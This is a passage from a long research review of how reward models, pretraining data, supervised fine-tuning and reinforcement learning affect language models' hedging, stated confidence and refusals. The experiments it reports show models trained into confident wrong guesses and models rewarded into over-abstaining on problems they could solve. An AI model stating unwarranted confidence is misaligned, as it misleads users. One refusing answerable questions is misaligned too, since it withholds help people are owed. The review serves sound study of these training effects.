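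The difference may arise partly because the audit averages over many kinds of text. A "probably" in a summary may only repeat doubt expressed in the source, while "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer often signals that the writer doesn't know. Raters might dislike the second much more, and the average would hide this. The reward model's loss could also exaggerate the difference. It has the same form as the DPO loss, so if a phrase reliably separates chosen replies from rejected ones, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss.

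The probe probably accounts for part of the difference. Its replies stopped before naming a city, so the reward model scored fragments unlike most of its training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same DeBERTa model on complete answers. The model scored a plain wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge 61–73% of the time, depending on the question set. These rates show a clear penalty on hedging but are far below 99.7%.

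No experiment cited here has trained two reward models on data that differ only in how raters treated hedges. That reward models learn this preference from raters is therefore inferred from a plausible mechanism and from the fact that raters and reward models show similar preferences about hedging.

### Current reward models penalize hedging more

Fein and colleagues also tested four newer reward models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2, a standard leaderboard. On four sets of questions, they compared the models' scores for "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should score a correct answer higher without the hedge and a wrong answer higher with it.

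For wrong answers, the table gives the range across the four question sets. The last two columns show how much less often the reward model scored the correct answer above an unhedged wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above the plain version | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
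| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The newer reward models are better at judging answers overall, but they penalize hedging more than the old one. A preference for short replies can't explain the penalty. Some newer reward models give long replies lower scores, but Fein and colleagues measured that effect with replies about 300 words longer, and the hedge adds only seven words. The DeBERTa model gives long replies higher scores and still penalizes hedges.

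On MMLU, the leaderboard leader, Skywork Llama 8B, scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer above a wrong one, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. Confidence that an answer is correct could justify preferring the plain version, but this model's preference hardly depended on whether it had ranked the correct answer higher.

Fein and colleagues then changed the reward models without retraining them. They averaged the internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, used the difference as a direction representing hedging, and removed that direction from the activations for each new reply. This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy from hedging, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. On MMLU, Skywork Llama 8B now scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it had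 ranked the answers correctly, but only 34% of the time when it had not. The model therefore already encoded some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but its general penalty for hedging had hidden it. The researchers did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so they don't show how much its wording would change.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied how a reward model's preferences affect a trained model. They measured confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 10, not hedges. They first compared two published models, one trained with PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm most often associated with RLHF) and one with DPO, with the versions from before that training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, both models' stated confidence was more concentrated at the top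 of the scale after training.

Next, the researchers attached random confidence scores to replies from an older version of RewardBench and compared four cases:

- the original chosen and rejected replies, with no scores attached;
- the chosen reply with low confidence (0 to 3) against the rejected reply with high confidence (7 to 10);
- the same chosen reply with high and with low confidence;
- the same rejected reply with high and with low confidence.

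Researchers tested a reward model, ArmoRM, and a DPO-trained model, whose change in probabilities can serve as a reward. Without confidence scores attached, both usually scored the reply that raters had chosen higher than the one they had rejected. When two identical replies differed only in their confidence scores, both models consistently favoured the one with high confidence, even if raters had rejected that reply. Both also preferred the rejected reply much more often when it had high confidence and the chosen reply had low confidence.

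Raters may not have taught this preference directly. Leng and colleagues note that reward-model datasets generally contain no explicit confidence levels. The reward models may instead have generalized from confident wording, or from how often high numbers go with good ratings.

The preference is somewhat selective in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues labeled answers with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had chosen the correct answer. The correlation ranged from 0.00 for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for Skywork Llama 8B.

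### Two ways to correct the reward

To find out whether this preference causes overconfidence, Leng and colleagues corrected it and trained again. Their first method, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on replies with random confidence scores attached. If R is the reward model's score, the loss for one pair of replies is

L = −ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

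The first term favours high confidence on replies that raters chose, and the second favours low confidence on replies they rejected. The method needs no answer key, but it uses raters' choices as a stand-in for correctness.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, scores what remains, and then adjusts that score:

reward = s + 2(s − m)(c − 0.5)

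Here s is the score without the confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A reply that scores 2 receives a reward of 3 if it states 100% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. A reply that scores 0 receives −1 if it states 100% confidence and 0.6 if it states 20%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for replies that score above average.

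This formula does not reward accurate percentages. The reward changes linearly with c, so a model that expects an above-average score earns the most reward by stating 100%, even if it is only slightly more likely than not to get one. Any improvement in calibration must come from training that stops well short of the optimum, or from a model that can't predict its score well.

### Retraining with the corrected rewards

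The researchers started with SFT checkpoints of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained them on 20,480 prompts. For PPO-M and PPO-C, they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Ordinary PPO used the prompts without these requests. A control, PPO†, included the requests but kept the original reward model. The table gives simple averages over six test sets for Llama3-8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

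| Version | Reward | Confidence requests in training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | No | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| PPO | Original | No | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| PPO† | Original | Yes | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
| PPO-M | Corrected reward model | Yes | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| PPO-C | Corrected calculation | Yes | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

The most informative comparison is between PPO† and PPO-M, which had the same starting model and prompts and differed only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model lowered the ECE on all six test sets for both Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. For Llama3-8B, average accuracy barely changed, so its improvement came from changes in its stated confidence.

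This experiment provides stronger causal evidence than the audit of preference data. In the audit, hedged texts may also have been less informed, less complete or longer, and any of these could have led to rejection. Here the researchers changed the reward and observed the effect on the model. However, they tested confidence scores given on request, so the result doesn't show that the same correction would bring back spontaneous hedges or "I don't know".

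The PPO† results also suggest that the original reward could push a model to state full confidence in every answer. Llama3-8B's results are what we would expect from such a model: on grade-school mathematics, it was right 10% of the time, with an ECE of 0.90 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and on an object-counting task, it was right 50% of the time, with an ECE of 0.50 and the same AUROC.

Ordinary PPO had a much weaker effect. In this setting, its ECE was lower than the SFT model's on four of the six test sets, although Leng and colleagues say that it worsened calibration. Rising accuracy explains some of the improvement. Another likely reason is that ordinary PPO's prompts did not ask for confidence, so the reward model had few confidence statements to score and its bias toward high numbers had little chance to affect training.

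The corrections mostly lowered confidence without making it much more informative. An AUROC of 0.56 is close to chance, and in Mistral-7B, AUROC was lower with PPO-M than with PPO† on five of the six test sets. A user would see fewer extreme confidence scores but still couldn't rely on the scores to identify wrong answers.

A DPO version of the method did better on this measure. Leng and colleagues added the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the standard DPO loss and continued training a Mistral-7B model that had already been trained with DPO. The average ECE for direct answers fell from 0.40 to 0.26, and the average AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Continued training with ordinary DPO on the same underlying pairs also lowered the ECE, to 0.32, but did not improve the AUROC. Some of the drop in ECE therefore came from the additional data, while the rise in AUROC seems to have come from the new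 terms.

### A length penalty can raise stated confidence

A newer experiment confirms that training with a reward model that scores hedged answers lower does not automatically make a language model state higher confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on a general-purpose set of prompts using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt. Their reward model was Skywork Llama 8B, the same one that almost always scored plain answers above hedged ones. With the ordinary reward, both stated confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level.

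The researchers penalized long replies by subtracting λ points per 100 tokens, with four training runs each for λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened replies as intended, but it also raised stated confidence and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, where the model only had to choose from a list, did not change.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that once longer replies stop raising the reward, training reinforces other features that still raise it, including confident wording. A length penalty also discourages hedging directly because hedges add tokens. At λ = 4, the penalty for a ten-token hedge is 0.4 points, whether or not the reward model also scores the hedge lower.

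The starting model had already been through post-training, so earlier stages may have already produced much of the effect of the reward model's preference. But the result fits Leng and colleagues' figures for ordinary PPO, and Moon's finding that preference optimization slightly lowered the share of very high confidence statements in most of the model families tested. It also means a developer can make a model more overconfident by trying to shorten its replies, even without rewarding confidence.

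## What pretraining text and instruction data teach about saying "I don't know"

Before preference optimization begins, a model has already learned habits of wording by imitating text. Pretraining text contains many hedges, but writers use them for politeness as well as doubt, and people who don't know an answer seldom write anything. The effect of instruction tuning depends largely on how its examples answer questions that the model itself cannot answer.

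### How writers use hedges

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, people expressed certainty more often when asking questions and hedged more often when answering them. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers.

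Many of these phrases had little to do with confidence in a fact. In 34 of 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, the writer was admitting inexperience or signalling that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In 25 of 100 uses of "I think" in answers, the writer was politely giving an instruction or a correction. Of 100 uses of "100%" outside computer code, only 3 expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

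Ulmer and colleagues review evidence that people also hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status or discussing serious consequences. Their own counts show that the choice and frequency of markers depend heavily on the kind of text. Hedges are also vague. In the studies they cite, "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%. A model that imitates these habits learns when writers in a given setting tend to hedge, which is only loosely related to when the model is likely to be wrong.

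### Why text seldom records ignorance

Someone who can't answer a question on a forum usually doesn't reply, and an author who doesn't know a date usually looks it up or leaves it out. Written text therefore contains far more statements by people who had the relevant information than admissions of not knowing. The admissions that do appear reflect gaps in the writer's knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's, as the birthday example showed.

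Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, explains what happens when a model imitates a better-informed author. Suppose that a restaurant critic ate the fish and describes it in a review. The model has only the name of the restaurant. To match the critic's style, it has to pick a plausible dish and then describe it as confidently as someone who had eaten it. If x is the text and h is the information that the author had, the probability of the text is

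P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where the sum runs over everything the author might have known. Sampling from P(x) gives the same results as drawing one possible h at random and then writing as though it were true.

Gao also notes the opposite case, in which a model that imitates a less-informed author appears to know less than it does. Pretraining text comes from authors who know more than the model and authors who know less, so it could make a model overconfident on one topic and too cautious on another.

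### What base models do with hedges

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), Chen, Lian and colleagues tested whether hedging emerges from pretraining alone. They trained a model with 318 million parameters on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no post-training. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, averaged 31 on 92 prompts about real historical events and 75 on 92 prompts about invented ones. It averaged 133 on another 92 prompts that attached an invented action to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

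The model's wording did not reflect this difference. It used phrases of uncertainty in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues trace this to a convention of the classical texts, in which an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. They consider the gap only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. They also found no hedging that tracked the models' knowledge in seven other base models, trained on English or Japanese.

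All eight models had at most 1.56 billion parameters, so larger base models might do better. Also, the perplexity of a prompt measures how unusual a statement is, not whether the model can answer a question about it. But the results do show that a model can encode the difference between real and invented history without learning to hedge about invented history.

Hedges also affect a base model's answers when they appear in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues added 50 openings to trivia questions, such as "I'm certain it's" and "I think it's", for GPT-3 to complete. Its average accuracy across four question sets was 40% after openings that expressed certainty and 47% after those that expressed uncertainty, the opposite of what we would expect if it treated these phrases as evidence about the speaker's knowledge. Most of the loss came from verbs that presuppose a fact. After "We realize it's",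 GPT-3 named the right capital only 14% of the time, although many other openings produced perfect accuracy on the same questions.

Stated percentages were no better a guide to accuracy. On TriviaQA, answers that followed "I'm 90% sure it's" were right 57% of the time. In 21 of 28 comparisons, GPT-3 gave the right answer a lower probability when "100%" replaced "90%" in the same opening. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 was imitating the way people use these phrases online. The counts from Stack Exchange make that plausible, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's training text, and nobody varied that text to test the explanation.

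### Tracing stated confidence to documents

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for training documents that influence a model's stated confidence. For each question, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence level. They then compared gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the model's weights. They estimated that a document was more influential if its gradient was more similar to the one that would make the stated confidence more probable.

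In OLMo 2 13B, documents about the question had more influence than documents about confidence in about 44% of pairings, compared with 59% in OLMo 2 7B and 54% in the older OLMo 7B. Xia and colleagues conclude that the 13B model may partly imitate the language of confidence without regard to the subject. Later training stages raised the share in some models and lowered it in others, but generally did not move it across 50%, so pretraining may largely determine which kind of document has more influence.

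One of their checks weakens this interpretation. When they left the confidence level out of the calculation, the results hardly changed (43% instead of 44% for the 13B model). They treat this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that the method does little to explain why a model states 90% rather than 60%. The search also matched words rather than meanings, so it could easily have missed influential documents.

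### The hypothesis about unknown facts

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that the examples used in instruction tuning can teach a model to make things up. According to a report of the talk in The Decoder, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a store of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to use that store. If an example asks for the genre of Star Wars and the model already has the answer, the model learns to report what it knows. If an example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model doesn't have the answer, the correct reply, "Solo", teaches it to give a title even when it doesn't know one.

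Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out the argument at more length and also describes the opposite error. When developers train a model on another model's replies, some replies may be "I don't know" where the model being trained knows the answer, which teaches it to withhold what it knows. Goldberg concludes that imitation can't solve the problem because the people who write the examples can't see what the model knows, so reinforcement learning is necessary.

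A reader objected in a comment on Goldberg's post that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper found fewer hallucinations after SFT than in the base model. But that paper counted as hallucinations information that a reply added to a supplied text, for example in a summary. Schulman's argument is about questions a model must answer from memory, so the two claims are compatible.

### Training on facts the model lacks

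In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis on Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They first asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Every training example had a correct answer, and the test questions covered other facts.

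The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 epochs it had learned all of them, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

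test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts raises U from 0 to 0.5 and should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions absent from the training set, though by less (the coefficient was −3.0).

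The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that it had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning. At the earlier stopping point, it correctly answered 95.6% of them.

These results support Schulman's prediction that unknown facts cause errors, but they are weaker evidence for the mechanism he proposed. No training example said "I don't know", so the model answered every question whether or not it had learned the unknown facts. After learning them, it gave more wrong answers but was no more willing to answer. Gekhman and colleagues think it learned a general habit of answering without support from its own knowledge, but interference between facts could also explain the errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study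 by Sun and colleagues in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Gekhman and colleagues cite two other experiments that found an effect in the same direction. Ren and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and much shorter training. Ghosal and colleagues found that models trained on well-known facts were more accurate than models trained on obscure ones. But instruction tuning usually lasts only a few epochs, and most of the harm to PaLM 2-S came from training much longer than that, so the effect in an ordinary chatbot may be small.

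Changing the labels had a larger effect than changing the length of training. In the set where half the questions were unknown, the researchers replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The table gives shares of all test questions, calculated from their figures.

| Label on unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
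| Correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new labels removed about 61% of the wrong answers but also 16% of the right ones, so the model had learned to abstain selectively.

### Unfamiliar examples set the default reply

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can't quickly learn a separate answer for each unfamiliar example, but can lower its average loss by learning what kind of reply such examples usually have. It should then give that kind of reply to any unfamiliar question.

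In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The first model's training set spread the correct options evenly over A, B, C and D. The second model's set did the same for familiar questions, but the correct option for every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new questions that were familiar, both models favoured the right option. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

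They then trained three models on TriviaQA with different labels:

- The first training set gave the correct answer to every question.
- The second gave "I don't know" as the reply to unfamiliar questions and the correct answer to the rest.
- The third contained as many "I don't know" replies as the second, but assigned them without regard to familiarity.

On unfamiliar test questions, the first model mostly gave wrong answers and the second increasingly abstained. The third model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. It had seen as many "I don't know" examples as the second model, so the difference came from whether those examples matched the gaps in the model's knowledge, not from how many there were. The third model's results also support the other half of the hypothesis, because it withheld answers to the kind of questions it could usually answer.

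Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can teach a model when to abstain is therefore too strong. Imitation worked once the researchers had measured what the model knew, which for TriviaQA took 12 sampled answers per question. But developers can't reuse the labels for another model, because each model has different gaps in its knowledge.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they used reinforcement learning. When a right answer earned a reward of 2 and either a wrong answer or an abstention earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0 instead, it increasingly abstained. Under the second rule, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

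After fine-tuning on ready-made biographies, Llama 2 7B wrote about obscure people in as much detail as about famous ones, and only 47% of the claims in its biographies were true. It had learned from the examples how much detail a biography usually contains, and it produced that much whether or not it had the facts.

### Better rankings and higher confidence

Fine-tuning also changes how well confidence scores separate good outputs from bad ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 scores, computed from token probabilities or from agreement between sampled outputs, on six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering and grade-school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the scores were worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. The paper concludes that developers can't predict the direction of the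 change and should test a score again after fine-tuning.

The even split is probably misleading. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the change for average token probability is almost the exact opposite of the change for average token entropy. For the BART model on question answering, for example, they are +0.626 and −0.638. We would expect this pattern if the study had treated high entropy as a sign of confidence instead of doubt. Several measures of disagreement between samples show the same reversal.

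Average token probability does not have this problem. Its ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, including all six models on question answering. Four of the five declines were in mathematics. Some of the improvement may reflect a poor starting point, because the outputs before SFT were often not attempts at the task.

The same score rose during training, even for outputs that had not improved. When Llama 3.1 8B was tested on question answering, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of the test items between the first epoch and the end of training. Confidence fell while quality rose on 12%. The study suggests that SFT raises the probability of text that resembles the training examples, whether or not it is correct. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at ranking its answers but still leave it overconfident.

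### Calibrated on one task, too confident on others

Cross-entropy favours calibrated token probabilities on the task that SFT trains, and unhedged replies can be appropriate there too. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about large cities, all with unhedged answers, and the model then answers such questions in the same way and is right 95% of the time. Few readers would want a hedge on each answer.

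Now suppose users ask about small towns, where the model is right 40% of the time. The examples taught it to reply with a plain statement, and nothing in them linked the form of a reply to how likely the answer was to be right. It therefore answers the new questions in the same way, even though its accuracy no longer justifies doing so. Its token probabilities might still be lower for the small towns, but its wording would not show this.

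### What SFT contributes before preference training

SFT can produce confident guessing without feedback from raters. The experiments on PaLM 2-S and Llama 2 7B used no preference comparisons or reward models, yet the models asserted answers to questions beyond their knowledge when their fine-tuning examples did the same. Examples containing facts the model doesn't know may therefore explain part of the rise in confident errors between the base and SFT checkpoints of Tulu 3.

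SFT also limits what later stages can reinforce, since reinforcement learning can't reward an "I don't know" that the model never produces. Goldberg therefore suggests teaching the phrase by imitation first. Schulman similarly proposed using SFT to teach the model to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

A mismatch between a model's knowledge and its training data can also affect reward models. Kang and colleagues built two reward models on Llama 2 7B, training one on text from GPT-3.5 and the other on text from Llama 2 7B itself. The first greatly overestimated the accuracy of replies on unfamiliar subjects, probably because many of its highly rated examples contained facts it could not verify. Reinforcement learning with the first reward model raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 53%, while using the second raised it to 64%.

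Developers have begun to match instruction data to what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta did this for Llama 3. Huang and colleagues still found a rise in confident errors in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, although preference optimization may have caused part of that rise.

The experiments on unknown facts don't show how SFT affects milder hedges. Their training examples contained either a full answer or "I don't know", and none taught the model to write "I think it's Nouakchott" when its answer was probable but not certain.

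## Experiments on what reinforcement learning does to confidence and refusal

Checkpoint comparisons leave the cause of a change uncertain. Training experiments give better evidence because researchers start several runs from the same model and change as little as possible between them. Such experiments confirm that reinforcement learning (RL) can almost eliminate abstention. They also suggest that RL has this effect only when nothing in the training makes "I don't know" worth more than a guess, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can have the same effect.

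### Training only on problems with answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured refusals before and after RL on competition mathematics. Their training set had about 40,000 problems, all with known answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, and a response counted as a refusal only if its final answer was exactly that phrase. They used PPO to train two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) for 200 steps.

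To create problems without answers, they had OpenAI's o3-mini edit existing ones in one of five ways:

- delete a necessary fact;
- make a fact vague, for example by replacing the numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers";
- add an impossible condition, such as a machine that makes 30 cans every 0 minutes;
- ask about a person or thing that the problem doesn't mention;
- delete the question itself.

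In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", the answer could also be 21, 37 or 40. A model trained with standard RL assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 edits and judged 87% properly unanswerable and the other 13% still solvable or obviously broken. Their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.52).

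The tests used 600 unanswerable word problems from a human-labelled set (UMWP), 1,032 factual questions with no answer (SelfAware) and 246 of the edited problems, which people had checked. Shi and colleagues report that refusals fell in every model on every test set, in some cases by more than 80%. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems before RL and 8% after. The models had seldom refused even before training, so the drops are smaller in percentage points.

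### How the reward removes refusals

Suppose a model replies eight times to the same problem, with two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Training makes a reply more likely if it earns more than expected and less likely if it earns less. GRPO uses the average reward of the eight replies as the expected reward, while PPO trains a second model to predict the expected reward.

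Each right answer scores 0.75 above the average, and every other reply scores 0.25 below it. These differences add up to +0.5 for the six attempts (2 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25) and −0.5 for the two abstentions. The update therefore favours attempting an answer over abstaining, even though four of the six attempts were wrong.

If the problem is too hard for the model, all eight replies earn 0. None is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from problems where abstaining would have been appropriate. Solvable problems do make abstention less likely, so over thousands of problems it can only become rarer. This is how training moves towards the optimum in the earlier worked example, where abstentions fell from 30% to 1%. The habit of answering then carries over to unanswerable problems because training never rewarded the model for treating them differently.

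### Adding problems without answers

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows refusal rates after standard RL and after RL with the mixed training set.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | Edited problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
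| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

In the three larger models, refusals rose far above their level before RL. The smallest model needed a training set with 30% unanswerable problems, perhaps because it so rarely wrote "I don't know" that training had little to reinforce. Accuracy on solvable mathematics problems fell modestly, by no more than 5 points on four of the five test sets and by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, which had only 40 problems.

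The SelfAware results are harder to interpret. Every SelfAware question was unanswerable, and all the answerable test questions were mathematics, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues nevertheless take the results as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

A larger share of unanswerable problems can also teach too much caution. Suppose that a share u of the training problems have no answer and the model can't tell which. Abstaining then earns u on average. Answering earns (1 − u)p, where p is the chance of solving a problem that does have an answer. Abstaining is better when

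p < u/(1 − u)

This limit is 11% when a tenth of the problems are unanswerable, 43% at three tenths and 100% at half. In the experiment, raising the unanswerable share from zero to half lowered accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% in Llama. Accuracy hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which may have been better at telling solvable problems from unanswerable ones. A model that can do this perfectly gains nothing by abstaining on a solvable problem, however unlikely it is to get it right.

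### Changing only the reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same factual questions, from the CRAG benchmark, with two different rewards. In one run, a right answer earned 1 and anything else, including an abstention, earned −1. In the other, an abstention earned 0, so answering raised the expected reward only if the chance of being right was above 50%. They also trained a version with SFT on the correct answers. The table shows results on CRAG without retrieved documents, with the share of abstentions calculated from the other two columns.

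| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| GRPO, abstention scored as an error | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| GRPO, abstention scored as 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The two GRPO runs had the same starting model, questions and algorithm, so the difference between 0% and 45% comes from the reward. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were similar. Abstention was 21% before training, fell to almost zero under the first reward and rose to 66% under the second.

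This and the results of Shi and colleagues make it unlikely that RL itself is the cause. RL increased abstention when developers rewarded it, while SFT eliminated abstention without any reward. A model can learn to abstain without unanswerable questions, because questions it usually gets wrong can also teach it to do so if a wrong answer is rewarded less than "I don't know". The unfavourable runs all lacked training questions for which abstaining was the better option. A developer can change that by altering the questions or the reward.

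Evidence is mixed on whether SFT before RL protects a model from hallucinating. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which SFT followed by RLVR reduced hallucinations and another in which RL often increased them even after SFT.

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs with the same scores of 1, 0 and −1 in which this happened early and the model never recovered. Many groups of replies contained only errors and abstentions, and training on such a group makes abstaining more likely. If the model stops attempting answers, it produces no correct ones for the reward to reinforce.

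Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how large the reward for abstaining can be before a model gives up attempting problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially solved 70% of the grade-school maths problems it attempted. If a right answer gets a reward of r and "I don't know" gets b, an attempt is worth 0.70r on average, so the model should keep answering as long as b is below 0.70r. The researchers tested the same rule in six other settings, involving logic problems and code. No run ended with the model giving up attempts if an attempt was initially worth more than abstaining. When the reward for "I don't know" was larger, the maths model came to abstain on at least 80% of the test problems, including many it could have solved.

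Their logic experiments also show that the expected reward at the start doesn't determine how the model ends up behaving. The model could claim without proof that a conclusion followed from given facts, which always earned some reward, or try to show that it did not follow, which earned more if the demonstration was valid. The researchers set the rewards so that the unproved claim had a slightly higher expected reward at first. In four runs, a program checked the demonstrations. The model initially made more unproved claims, then got better at the demonstrations, and ended up correctly rejecting 68–85% of the false conclusions. In four other runs, demonstrations were rewarded at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate. In all four, the model ended up claiming that nearly every false conclusion was true.

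### False claims inside rewarded replies

A right-or-wrong reward applies to the whole reply, including mistakes in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions, collected false claims from the reasoning behind correct final answers, and turned each claim into a multiple-choice question. After training rewarded a reply, the models chose its false claim 4.8 percentage points more often on average, even if the reasoning later retracted it. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.2 points.

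In another version of the test, every specific option was false and "None of the above" was correct. Models chose it 7.2 points less often after training had rewarded the claim, with no consistent change for unrewarded claims. RL can therefore create confidence in particular falsehoods as well as a general habit of answering. The test doesn't measure how often models would repeat these claims when writing freely.

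### The same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO

Xie and colleagues studied how training affects a model's confidence when it does answer, which the experiments on refusal don't show. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each, one with SFT, one with GRPO and one with DPO, on examples from the same seven tasks. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured the probability of the chosen label relative to the other permitted labels. For maths and trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

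| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
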